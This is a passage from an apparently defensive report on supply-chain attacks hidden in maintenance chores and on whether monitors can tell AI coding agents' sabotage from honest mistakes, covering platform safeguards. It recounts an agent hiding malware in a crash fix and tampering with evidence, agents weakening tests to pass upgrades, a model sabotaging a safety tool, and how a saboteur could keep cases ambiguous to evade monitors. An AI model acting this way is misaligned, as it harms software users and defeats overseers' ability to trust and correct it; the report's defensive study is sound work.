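Dependency bumps are hard to review partly because of their length, but also because the code that will run is in someone else's project. A reviewer can read every line of the diff without seeing any of that code. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) introduced Depdive, a tool that reports how much of the code in an update has been reviewed and which parts of the package are missing from the project's repository. The trigger for the xz backdoor was in the released package but missing from the repository.

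It's less clear that people approve dependency updates with little scrutiny. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' pull requests for dependency management merged at consistently high rates, as did those for documentation and for CI and build work. But *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) found no sign that bots' pull requests merge more easily than people's in nf-core, a community that shares workflows for analyzing scientific data. People's pull requests took a median of 0.39 days to merge, compared with 0.43 for Renovate's and 0.54 for Dependabot's. The community merged 98 percent of Renovate's updates but only 72 percent of Dependabot's. These results come from one community with its own habits, but they're enough to keep the rating at medium.

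Binary test files are the hardest to read, but they rank only fifth because a test file normally does nothing until another part of the project uses it. In xz, that part was a build file.

### Changes that run with secrets or reach many users

A CI/CD edit is usually short, and someone who knows workflows can often see what it does. The danger comes from what the workflow can access when it runs.

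More of the known incidents involve CI/CD than any other chore. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* describes a commit prepared for the 2026 attack on Trivy, a security scanner. The commit carried a real maintainer's name and was titled as a small CI fix. But most of the CI/CD attacks relied on stolen tokens, so they are good evidence of how far such attacks can reach but little evidence of whether a reviewer would have been fooled.

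Ordinary workflow edits also contain many unintentional flaws. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) used two language models to look for security weaknesses in 4,022 agent pull requests that touched sensitive files. They found at least one in 38.9 percent of the pull requests. Most of the weaknesses were references to outside code that were loose enough to let an attacker swap in a new version. They found the highest rate, 87.6 percent, for CI files and Docker files (which describe the environment a program runs in). Nothing in these results suggests intent, so a reviewer who finds a weak line in a workflow will usually be right to put it down to carelessness.

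Files that instruct coding agents are even easier to read, yet reviewers still rarely examine them. *The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026), a maintainer's account of the Miasma attack, describes one similar incident, in which a commit titled "chore: update dependencies" added settings files for several coding agents to his projects. The match isn't exact, because most of these files contained settings rather than written instructions.

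Build and release upkeep ranks first because its generated files are hard to read and its output goes to every user. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, attackers got into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, as early as 2019 and put malicious code into a signed update that reached about 18,000 organizations. This attack is evidence only of reach, since the attackers broke into the build system and didn't need to pass anything off as upkeep. The evidence for cover comes from xz and the figures for review comments.

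### Few documented cases of malicious migrations

There is very little evidence that attackers have used configuration migrations as cover, though they seem ideal for it. A migration can change many files at once, and it may replace settings that nobody remembers choosing.

The closest case is the attack on ETHcode, an extension for people who write programs for the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2025 a new account opened a pull request titled "Modernize codebase with viem integration and testing framework". The account claimed to be adding features and removing old configurations and dependencies, which must have looked helpful in a project that had been quiet for more than six months. The security company ReversingLabs found that two of about 4,000 changed lines were malicious. One added a harmful dependency and the other loaded it. A project member and GitHub's Copilot had reviewed the pull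 request and, between them, requested minor changes but flagged nothing suspicious.

This is one of the few public cases in which reviewers clearly looked at a harmful change and missed the harm. The attacker had no stolen token, and had no reputation because the account was created that same day. The extension had nearly 6,000 installations and normally updated automatically. But the pull request was a general modernization, and the harm came through a dependency, so the case belongs at least as much in the second row of the table as in the sixth.

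Malicious changes to configuration files are much more common than malicious migrations. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (2026) covers PolinRider, a North Korean campaign. Of 2,417 newly found repositories, 2,270 had malicious code in a configuration file, typically one for a tool that runs during the build. Another 142 had it in a font file, which reviewers can't read, as with the xz test files. OpenSourceMalware says developers almost never inspect these configuration files line by line, and Trend Micro, another security company, reports that attackers choose files that developers are less likely to read closely. Neither company measured how people review such files, and OpenSourceMalware doesn't say that anyone presented the changes as migrations. Most of the affected repositories belonged to individuals, who may have had no reviewer.

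Research on normal migrations doesn't settle the matter either. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure settings, such as those controlling servers, networks and access. They note that such a change can open a network path or grant a permission. They put migrations in a separate category, but it isn't one of the categories they labeled reliably enough to support conclusions.

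In their broader results, agents' pull requests were about four times as large as people's, which makes them harder to review. But when an agent's involvement was disclosed, projects were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge its work than a person's, even for the same type of change in the same repository. When the involvement showed only in the commit records, projects accepted agents' work about as often as people's on most types of change. This may be because reviewers are stricter when they know an agent did the work. In any case, the four medium ratings for migrations are mostly placeholders.

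### Why fixes and documentation come last

Small bug fixes have worked less well as cover than the number of incidents suggests. In both the PHP and myNetwork incidents, people reading the diff caught the harmful change. A reader can check a small fix against the few lines it should change, but has nothing so definite to check a lock-file update against.

Documentation ranks last because no computer runs it. The wfx attacker used a documentation title only on pull requests that tested stolen tokens. But the line between documentation and instructions is getting less clear. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents routinely read a project's introductory files and comments while they work. A page that an agent will treat as guidance should get the rating for instruction files, even if its author wrote it for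 people.

### The cases nobody caught

A serious objection to any ranking like this is that the known incidents are the ones people noticed. A kind of chore that hid harmful changes perfectly would have no known incidents and would look safe.

People seem to miss a lot, judging by how they discovered some of the biggest campaigns. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the security company SafeDep uncovered Megalodon only after finding malicious versions of one package, Tiledesk, which its maintainer had unknowingly published from a poisoned repository. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 500 malicious pull requests titled "ci: update build configuration". It ran for three weeks before anyone publicly identified it, although the attacker made many basic mistakes.

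The number of repositories known to be affected by PolinRider also depended on how hard people looked. OpenSourceMalware had confirmed 675 in March 2026 and 4,367 by July, and it still considers the July figure an undercount. Only two of the repositories found in the July search had appeared in the search published in April.

These were all large, repetitive campaigns, so anyone who found one example could search for the rest. A single careful change in one project leaves no such pattern. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), a report on an industry meeting about supply-chain security, concludes that malicious commits remain hard to detect. The large number of CI/CD incidents may therefore partly reflect how easy those attacks are to count.

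This is why the table doesn't score incidents. That only partly avoids the problem, because some of the evidence for the ratings also comes from incidents. The ratings for build files and dependency bumps depend on incidents least, since comment counts and the length of a lock file would be the same if nobody had ever discovered an attack. Binary test files are the most likely to be underrated. Their low score for reach comes from a single attack, which Freund caught because logins were slow.

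### Would an agent pick the same chores?

The other objection is that nearly all of these incidents involve human attackers, and an agent may behave differently. An attacker with a stolen token chooses targets that hold secrets, while an agent usually works on whatever chore someone else assigns it.

Agents also do a somewhat different mix of work from people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed agent pull requests with 6,135 from people. After new features and bug fixes, the most common tasks for agents were documentation (11.95 percent) and tests (7.22 percent), while for people they were chores (13.32 percent) and build work (9.60 percent). If that holds generally, agents have fewer chances to make harmful changes through the kinds of work in the top rows of the table. But Watanabe and colleagues found more build work in Claude Code's pull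 requests than in people's, so the mix probably depends on the agent and on how each study sorts the work.

The clearest case of an agent hiding malware in maintenance doesn't fit the ranking well. In the myNetwork incident, Mythos 5 chose a crash fix, which is near the bottom of the table. But a useful fix is a natural way to win a stranger's trust, and an agent already trusted with a project's releases wouldn't need to do that. The incident is also a single case from a cyberattack test, so it can't show what agents prefer.

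The campaign Wiz describes is only a little more informative. Wiz believes the attacker used AI to adapt the malicious code to each project, but nothing in its account shows that an AI system chose the disguise, and the title was the sort that human attackers already favored. Fewer than 10 percent of the attempts succeeded, mostly against small hobby projects.

The ranking is a better guide to where a harmful change would be hard to notice than to where an agent would put one. An unreadable file is equally hard to review whether a person or an agent adds it, and a workflow has access to the same secrets whoever edits it. Researchers don't yet have good tests for how often agents make each kind of change harmful. Jha and colleagues found that existing benchmarks don't adequately represent realistic changes to CI/CD pipelines, the chore with the most known attacks.

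## Can a harmful change be told from an honest mistake?

A monitor usually can't tell a deliberately harmful change from an honest mistake by the diff alone. Coding agents make insecure changes by accident so often that a deliberate one may not stand out. The monitor can learn more from the change's description, the agent's other changes, its logs and its answers to questions, though each of these can also mislead.

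### Vulnerable versions chosen by accident

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents and people pick dependency versions with already known vulnerabilities. They collected 117,062 dependency changes from the manifests in 33,596 agent pull requests and 6,618 human ones from popular GitHub projects, and sorted them into additions, removals and updates. They then looked up each added or updated version in a vulnerability database. They counted a version as vulnerable only if someone had published the flaw before the pull request.

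| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Additions and updates | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Chose a known-vulnerable version | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixed minus introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

The last row counts dependency changes rather than vulnerabilities, and one bad version can contain several flaws. The paper's breakdown by severity lists 2,418 flaws that agents introduced and 1,439 that they fixed, a much wider gap than the row shows.

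Singla and colleagues don't know whether the agents and people were doing similar tasks, so they offer the human figures only as context. The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, and the agents' averaged fewer than two. Many of the human pull requests were probably made specifically to update dependencies, which tends to remove old vulnerabilities. The difference in the last row may therefore reflect the type of task more than the quality of the work. The percentages are a fairer comparison, though still not a controlled one.

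Nothing in the study suggests that agents chose vulnerable versions on purpose. A fixed version was available for 87 percent of the agents' vulnerable choices. For 37 percent, the fix required a major version upgrade, compared with 13 percent for people, so agents were often choosing very old versions. An innocent explanation is that the version numbers come from their training data, which is out of date by the time anyone uses the model.

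In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) found good evidence for this explanation. They gave two agents 60 programming tasks that called for outside code but didn't mention dependencies, and ran each task three times. In runs where the agent used a dependency, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 (29 percent) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39 percent). Both agents did so in every run with a GitHub Actions workflow, where no standard command looks up the newest version and they relied on memory. Neither did so in JavaScript or Python projects, where they mostly used tools that fetch the newest version. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable. The tasks were also new features rather than maintenance, but relying on memory for version numbers would affect both kinds of work.

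### Errors that look worse

The weaknesses that Sakib and colleagues found in their 4,022 agent pull requests were also mostly ordinary. About 82 percent of the 8,701 concerned the supply chain, mainly the loose version references already described.

Nearly all of the weaknesses they rated critical were passwords or keys written into a file, which sounds much more suspicious. But of 272 such findings that they examined, only 74 were genuine credentials, and reviewers and security tools had raised a warning about only 14 of those. People had added about two-thirds of the 74, even though the pull requests were the agents'. An investigator should therefore check whether the agent wrote the line before asking what it intended.

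Agents' errors are common outside maintenance too. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real users' sessions with coding agents. Using a security scanner, it found that commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone.

Other errors change how a program behaves. *Update from Hell* introduces DEPBENCH, a benchmark of 203 real dependency upgrades that each broke something in the project. Each agent got the project as it was before the upgrade and had an hour to move it to the new version. The researchers then ran tests that the agents hadn't seen. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Copilot's command-line tool, solved 100 of the 203. Newer models would probably do better, but the kinds of failure are still informative. Across ten combinations of model and tool, 1,262 attempts failed, and in 397 of them the agent's code ran but did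 the wrong thing.

A project's own tests can miss errors like this. The paper cites a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated upgrade that passed the company's safety checks and then failed for users.

One of the upgrades moved the ArcadeDB database to a new version of a query engine. The new version stops with an error when a calculation produces a whole number too large to store. In two runs, agents using GPT-5.5 added code to keep the old behavior, which suppressed the error. A suspicious reviewer could think the agents were quietly removing a safeguard, but they seem to have been trying to keep the program working as before, which is usually what an upgrade calls for.

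In 71 failed attempts, the agent substantially weakened or bypassed the project's tests. Agents don't do that by mistyping, so these edits were deliberate in some sense. But an agent that weakens a test to get its upgrade through is probably trying to finish the task, not harm the project's users. An investigator therefore has to ask separately whether the agent meant to make the change and whether it meant to cause harm.

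### What an ordinary error rate can hide

At the rate Singla and colleagues found, an agent that adds or updates 200 dependencies would choose about five versions with known vulnerabilities, and any number from one to nine would be unremarkable. If the agent chose a sixth vulnerable version on purpose, the total would still look normal, and the diff would show the same kind of one-line change as for the other five.

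One vulnerable software version is poor grounds for accusing an agent of sabotage, because carelessness often introduces such versions. Such a change is some evidence of intent only if sabotage would produce it much more often than carelessness does. Code that sends a project's passwords to a stranger is stronger evidence, because an agent is very unlikely to write that by accident.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) looks for public reports of AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims, and its classifier treats doubtful cases as ordinary errors. That makes sense for counting incidents, where false accusations would make the count unreliable. The same default is much riskier for a monitor checking a release, because a careful saboteur would try to keep every case doubtful. The paper also notes that incompetence becomes a less believable excuse for some behavior as models improve.

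### Comparing the change with its description and with other changes

A mismatch between the stated task and the actual change is often the easiest sign to check, as when a harmful change to PHP's source code was labeled a typo fix.

But agents also misdescribe honest work. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent pull requests on whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had really changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. They found a serious mismatch in 1.7 percent of pull requests overall and 4.0 percent of chores, the highest rate of the six types of task. The figure for chores comes from only 24 cases. When the researchers checked the score against their own judgments, about a quarter of the mismatches it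 flagged were false, and it missed nearly half of the real ones.

The type of mismatch is more informative than the rate. Gong and colleagues sorted 432 mismatched pull requests by hand. In 45.4 percent, the description claimed work that wasn't in the diff, which wastes a reviewer's time but can't hide harmful code. In 22.0 percent, the description left out significant changes, as the PHP commit's title did. A monitor should therefore focus most on what a description omits, especially if the omitted part affects secrets or releases. Reviewers don't reliably object, since projects merged 11 of the 24 mismatched chore pull requests.

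A pattern across several changes can also help distinguish a harmful change from an honest mistake. In xz, several chores that looked harmless one at a time turned out to serve the same backdoor. But agents can repeat honest mistakes too. The two agents that Sharma and colleagues tested came from different companies, yet both made the same mistake in all 60 GitHub Actions runs, which suggests a shared weakness rather than a plan.

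An investigator can rerun an agent's task to see whether it makes the same choice again, which isn't possible with a human suspect. If a different model also makes that choice, it was more likely an ordinary error. If the choice disappears when the investigator removes text written by outsiders, that suggests prompt injection. Anthropic used reruns like these to study the PyPI incident.

A few clean reruns prove little, though. The model in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment sabotaged the safety tool in 12 percent of attempts. At that rate, five attempts in a row would include no sabotage about half the time.

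### Logs and answers

An agent's action log lists the files it read, the commands it ran and often its written reasoning, which can clear the agent as well as incriminate it. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tasks, both agents usually chose an old version of Kotlin, a programming language, which would look careless in a diff. But the logs show that the project had to work with an old version of Java, and that DeepSeek had tried one Kotlin release after another until one worked. A reviewer can check this reason. In another run, DeepSeek saw the newest version of a database package but chose a much older one "for predictability". That choice was deliberate and the reason was weak, but there was no sign of malice.

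According to AISI, logs from the myNetwork incident showed that the agent researched the project's maintainers and considered adopting a new identity after someone challenged it, which rules out an honest mistake about the code. But the logs didn't show whether the agent knew its targets were real, so they seem to be better evidence of what an agent was trying to do than of what it believed.

People and models can also read the same log differently. For DEPBENCH, two models sorted the failed attempts by cause, using the full record of each run and the correct solution. They agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) before a third model settled their differences. Judging intent should be harder than sorting errors by type. The commands an agent runs are probably safer evidence than its written reasoning, which misled one of Anthropic's monitors in the PyPI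 case.

Reviewers can question the author of a suspicious change, but this can fail, as it did in a dispute over the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the kernel's developers deliberately flawed patches to study whether reviewers would catch them. In April 2021, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman challenged more faulty patches from the university. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports that the students who sent these patches attributed them to a new static analyzer, a program that looks for bugs without running the code. Kroah-Hartman didn't accept this explanation and banned contributions from the university.

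The students may well have been telling the truth. Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, quotes Kangjie Lu of the university as saying that the deliberate experiment consisted of just four patches, all from August 2020, one of which was valid. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader wrote that the later patches were made in good faith but were so bad that they were "indistinguishable from bad faith acting". Another thought Kroah-Hartman's suspicion was fair, given what had happened before.

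An honest agent can also respond badly to questions. Sharma and colleagues built a tool, also called YUL, that rejects outdated versions and names the ones to use instead. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that this advice was a prompt injection, because the new versions came out after its training. In one of these runs, it insisted that a real version didn't exist. Opus accepted the same advice without suspicion, apparently because Claude Code identified the message as coming from a check the user had installed. Stubbornness is weak evidence of bad intent, at least when the agent has a reason to distrust the person or program correcting it.

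Tampering with the evidence when challenged, as the agent in AISI's test did, is a stronger sign that a change was deliberate. Replacing faulty code after an objection is normal, so an investigator should check whether the agent admits what the earlier code was.

### Does intent need to be settled?

There is a good case for having a monitor stop any vulnerable version, whatever the agent's intent. Such a version puts users at risk whether the agent chose it through carelessness, sabotage or someone else's instructions, and trying to prove intent first would only cause delay.

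YUL checks each dependency against the official registry before the agent can save the change. With YUL installed, Opus corrected 39 of 42 outdated choices and DeepSeek corrected 52 of 54. Sharma and colleagues also simulated a prompt injection by telling Claude Code to add a package that doesn't exist and not to look it up. Claude Code followed the instructions, and YUL blocked the change, just as it would have blocked an honest mistake.

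For changes that nobody has merged yet, this view is mostly right. Sending a pull request back takes little effort, and the reviewer doesn't have to accuse anyone. But a rule catches only the problems it describes. A rule requiring the newest version wouldn't block a newly poisoned release, and could even lead a project to adopt it. The success rates above also come from agents that weren't trying to defeat the tool. A saboteur might adapt to a check, so a monitor tested only on honest mistakes may do worse against deliberate harm.

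The distinction matters more once a project has merged the changes, because it determines how far back to look. The project can usually fix an honest mistake on its own, but a deliberately harmful change puts everything from the same source in doubt. The Linux developers went back over 435 commits from the University of Minnesota, and the report on that review thanks 85 people for the work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and later work had already fixed another 25. About 15 percent were faulty, although the kernel's advisory board had said early on that the vast majority seemed to be in good faith (statement relayed in Corbet (2021), *A statement on the UMN mess*).

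One LWN reader argued for reverting all suspicious patches at once and restoring them after review. Others replied that nobody could blindly undo some 400 patches. The results support the replies, since a blanket reversal would have brought back many bugs that the good patches had fixed. Kroah-Hartman had prepared the reversals, but developers reviewed each one, and he dropped those where the original patch was sound.

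The cause also determines the remedy. If agents are making honest mistakes, better instructions can help. DEPBENCH tested a short guide telling agents to read the migration notes, find all the affected code and check the result. With the guide, the best combination solved 115 of the 203 upgrades instead of 100. If an outsider planted instructions, the project has to find that text and keep its agents from acting on it, or the next agent may obey it too. If the agent was pursuing a goal of its own, neither remedy would solve the problem. Its developer would need to investigate the model, and every other project using the model would have reason to want to know about the incident.

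## Which changes do platforms already hold back or delay?

Some platforms treat certain maintenance changes as sensitive, however the agent describes them. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents on GitHub, blocks their changes to dependency files, CI/CD workflows and agents' instruction files unless the project's owners choose otherwise. GitHub also holds suspicious workflow runs until a person approves them, and its update bot waits three days after a new release before proposing it. Rules like these work without anyone judging the agent's intent, but they also hold up legitimate updates, which are much of what people use agents for.

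### One dependency bump under three policies

GitHub Agentic Workflows turns a developer's plain-English description of a recurring task, such as finding out why tests failed, into a CI/CD workflow. GitHub made the tool generally available on October 28, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a design that assumes an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't". The agent therefore gets no secrets and can't change the project directly. It records the changes it wants, and after it finishes, a separate job checks them and applies those the workflow's settings allow.

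This job also enforces the rules on protected files. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists the files that have this status by default:

- Manifests and lock files for JavaScript, Python, Java, Go and several other languages.
- Agents' instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.
- The .github folder, which contains CI/CD workflows and Dependabot's settings, and every other top-level folder whose name starts with a dot.
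- CODEOWNERS, the file that determines who has to review which changes.
- README and other common documentation, because agents often read it as background.

Suppose an agent in this system upgrades glob from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 in js-wacz and repairs the code that the new version breaks. The upgrade changes two protected files, the manifest and the lock file, so the result depends on which of three policies the project has chosen.

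Under the default policy, the job blocks the whole patch, including the repairs to ordinary code. It reports which protected files triggered the block and suggests the setting that would send such changes to a person. It also cancels the agent's other pending requests from that run, such as posting a comment.

If the project has chosen to send these changes to a human, the job opens an issue instead of a pull request. The issue has a warning, instructions to review the changes carefully, and a link for turning them into a pull request.

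If the project allows changes to protected files, the agent's work becomes an ordinary draft pull request. By default, these pull requests don't start the project's CI/CD workflows, so the new version of glob wouldn't run in those workflows until someone started them.

Someone would normally have to approve the draft anyway, so the second policy mainly adds a warning and an extra step. These may still be useful, because Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on most agent pull requests.

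A project can also make narrower exceptions by removing a single file from the protected list, or by listing the only files a workflow may change. A workflow limited to the manifest and the lock file could do simple version bumps, but it couldn't complete the glob upgrade, which also needed changes to source code or tests.

The policies apply whatever reason the agent gives, so a long and fluent explanation doesn't help a harmful change get through. The default list covers dependency bumps and CI/CD edits well. It also includes the main build files for Java, because Maven and Gradle keep dependencies and build instructions together, but it leaves out build files for C programs such as xz and all binary test files. A project can protect those files by allowing the agent to change only files on a list that excludes them. Even that would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because its trigger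 was never in a pull request.

The protections also depend on how the owner sets up the workflow. They don't cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission, or jobs that the owner has added, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). In its FAQ, GitHub calls these "separate trust boundaries" and recommends routing writes through the checking job.

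### Claude Code protects different files

Claude Code often runs on a developer's own computer, and its rules mostly cover what an agent could do there. Anthropic's documentation lists protected paths, including the folder where Git keeps a project's history, Claude Code's own settings, settings for code editors and package managers, and files that run automatically when someone opens a terminal. The list does not include manifests, lock files or GitHub's workflow folder.

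The protection for these paths depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most edits. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, it can edit ordinary project files without asking, and an AI classifier decides whether it may change a protected path. The classifier can therefore approve such a change without any person seeing it. Another mode turns off nearly all checks, including those on protected paths, and Anthropic says to use it only in an isolated environment.

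| Change by the agent | GitHub Agentic Workflows, default settings | Claude Code, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest or lock file | Blocked | Edit goes through |
| CI/CD workflow | Blocked | Edit goes through, but the classifier blocks a commit that would leak secrets |
| Claude Code's settings folder | Blocked | The classifier decides |
| Ordinary source code | Becomes a draft pull request | Edit goes through |

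So an agent in auto mode could edit both of js-wacz's dependency files without triggering any special rule. The classifier's decision depends more on what a change would do than on which file it edits. By default, it blocks an agent from turning off CI checks, weakening a test that guards a security feature, or merging a pull request that no human has approved. An ordinary workflow edit can pass, but the result depends on a model's judgment, whereas GitHub relies on a list of files.

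The difference makes some sense, because a developer using Claude Code can look at the changes before sharing them, while an agentic workflow may run overnight with nobody watching. But auto mode is meant to let developers leave the agent unwatched, and by default it lets the agent push commits to most of the project's branches, including the main one. A project that relies on human review should therefore enforce that review on GitHub, where the rules apply whichever tool the developer uses.

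Users can also add their own deny rules, which block an action in every mode. Anthropic recommends them for anyone who needs a firm guarantee, because an instruction typed into the conversation can be lost when Claude Code shortens the record of a long session.

### Holds and new defaults in 2026

GitHub's most direct response to the year's attacks on CI/CD workflows was to start holding workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious. It has done this in public repositories since July 28, 2026. A held run can't start until someone with permission to change the project approves it while signed in to the website (GitHub, 2026). The sign-in requirement is presumably meant to stop an attacker who has only a stolen token from approving the run.

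The hold seems to have worked against the Gheist campaign in public repositories. It didn't stop the wfx attacker's program from running in many repositories in November, though some of those may have been private.

Owners can't easily judge how many harmful runs the hold misses. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that GitHub hasn't disclosed which signals it uses or how many legitimate runs it expects to stop. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers would read the details too. TechRepublic advises owners to check who started a held run, what changed in the workflow files, which permissions the run requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code. It also warns against approving unclear runs just to clear the queue.

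Other changes limit what an outsider's pull request can do. Many workflows use a component called actions/checkout to fetch a project's code. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version that by default refuses common ways of loading an outsider's unreviewed code into a workflow with access to secrets. Gooding (2026) reports that GitHub also plans to block pull_request_target, the trigger behind many of these workflows, starting December 2 unless owners opt in to it. A feature still in public preview, which GitHub (2026) announced in June, lets administrators list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them.

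Package registries have changed their defaults too. JavaScript packages used to be able to run scripts on a developer's computer as soon as npm installed them. *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) explains that version 12 of the npm tool, released on July 8, skips those scripts unless the project has approved the package. The project records its approvals in the manifest, so the manifest now helps determine which packages can run code during installation. This is another reason to treat it as sensitive.

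PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, so that an attacker with a stolen token can't add malware to a version people already trust. According to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026), no confirmed attack on PyPI had used this method, so the rule is a precaution.

npm has added two holds as well. It makes an important account read-only for 72 hours after the owner changes its email address or uses a recovery code. And with an optional feature called staged publishing, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second form of identification. In InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), a commenter explains that an attacker who had taken over the project's workflow would still need to get through this separate step.

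InfoQ observes that the moderate protections arrive automatically, while the strongest remain optional. That is understandable, because strict defaults break things. Even the new rule on install scripts will stop some builds whose owners never looked at what ran during installation. But small projects with one tired maintainer are probably the least likely to turn on the optional protections, and some of them have many users.

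### What the older defenses answer

Developers worried about supply-chain attacks long before coding agents were common. Most of the older defenses apply unchanged to agents' work, and each deals with a different problem.

| Defense | What it checks or prevents | Known case where it could have helped | Known case it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners for sensitive files | A change going in without approval from someone who knows the file | ETHcode, if a specialist had checked the new dependency | xz, where the attacker was a maintainer |
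| Exact versions | New code arriving without any change to the project | tj-actions, for projects that didn't update | tj-actions, for projects that accepted the update |
| Waiting before adopting a release | Use of a bad release before anyone notices it | tj-actions, found within a day | event-stream, available for more than seven weeks |
| Signed build records | A package that didn't come from the project's usual build | xz, if users had insisted on a record | SolarWinds, where attackers controlled the build |
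| Rebuilding from source | A program that doesn't match its source code | xz and perhaps SolarWinds | The PHP commits, which were in the source code |

#### Named owners

Projects on GitHub can use a CODEOWNERS file to name the people responsible for particular files. In late 2025 GitHub added a stricter option that lets administrators require a set number of approvals from a chosen team before anyone merges changes to certain files or folders (*Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets*, 2025). Administrators can also apply the rule across an organization.

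This could help with the neglect of build files that Nejati and colleagues found. It works only if the project has suitable reviewers, and even Qt had very few for its build system. Requiring their approval for every small edit would also slow honest work, and could lead them to approve edits without reading them.

#### Exact versions

Pinning a dependency to an exact version prevents new code from being installed without notice. Package managers have long used lock files for this, but until recently GitHub's workflows had no equivalent.

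GitHub made lock files for workflows generally available on October 28, 2026. The file records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions that those actions depend on (GitHub, 2026). The workflow then keeps running those commits even if someone moves a tag. Administrators can require the file, and Dependabot updates it in the same pull request that updates the action.

A lock file doesn't help once a project accepts a bad update, as some users of tj-actions did. When GitHub (2026) introduced the feature, it warned that locking doesn't show whether a dependency is safe and that developers should review it first.

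Pinning can also delay a security improvement. When GitHub extended the safer actions/checkout behavior to older supported versions in July, workflows that followed a moving label such as "v4", the kind of label that spread the tj-actions attack, received it automatically. According to TechRepublic, workflows pinned to an exact commit had to update before they got the same protection.

#### Waiting periods

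Since July 14, 2026, Dependabot has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it as a routine update. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says the delay gives maintainers and the community time to catch a bad release. Owners can change the waiting period or turn it off. Package managers can also enforce a delay, which covers packages that a developer or an agent installs without Dependabot. Holloran's *Dependency Cooldowns* lists npm, pnpm, Yarn and Bun as tools that can refuse very new releases.

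GitHub announced the wait without figures on how many bad releases it would block. Known incidents suggest it would stop attacks that are noticed quickly, such as the one on tj-actions, but not those that take longer to detect. Stopping both the xz and event-stream attacks would have required a wait of about two months, which few projects would accept for every update.

A delay can help even if every project waits, because companies scan new packages without waiting for users to install them. This answers the common worry that if every project waited three days, nobody would be using the release and finding its problems. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that a delay gives those companies time to scan and, unlike a detection rule, doesn't need constant updating as attackers find new disguises. Another called it "the lowest tech solution to a technological problem". That seems a weak objection,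 since a simple measure that stops some attacks is worth having, but the delay does depend on the scans being good at finding harmful code.

#### Signed build records

Build provenance is a signed record of how a package was made, usually including the source code, the exact commit and the build service. Users can check it to confirm that a package came from the project's normal build and not from somewhere else, such as an attacker's computer. An ordinary signature shows only who signed the package, so it didn't help with xz. Jia Tan would have found it harder to supply a record of an automatic build from the repository, because the repository didn't contain the trigger.

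A related npm feature, trusted publishing, lets a project's approved workflow publish a package without a long-lived token. This addresses a common cause of the attacks on CI/CD workflows by leaving no such token to steal. According to InfoQ, GitHub's engineers describe removing these credentials as the most effective step against theft of secrets.

InfoQ also reports a dispute over whether delays are a poor substitute for having authors sign their packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. One commenter argued that those distributions are safer mainly because few people can push updates and each update takes time, and that a compromised build system will sign bad packages too. That last problem occurred in the SolarWinds attack. Signing therefore helps most when attackers have stolen someone's credentials and least when they have taken over the build.

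#### Rebuilding from source

A reproducible build gives exactly the same program each time anyone builds the same source code in the same way. A second party can then rebuild a program independently and look for differences. This check doesn't require trusting the original build system, so it could in principle have exposed the SolarWinds attack, though only to someone with access to the company's private source code.

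Malka's experiment with xz showed that such a comparison can reveal a backdoor, but only in a build where the backdoor activates. It also can't reveal a harmful change in the source code itself. If an agent adds a bad dependency in a pull request and someone merges it, every uncompromised rebuild will include it.

### The price of holding updates back

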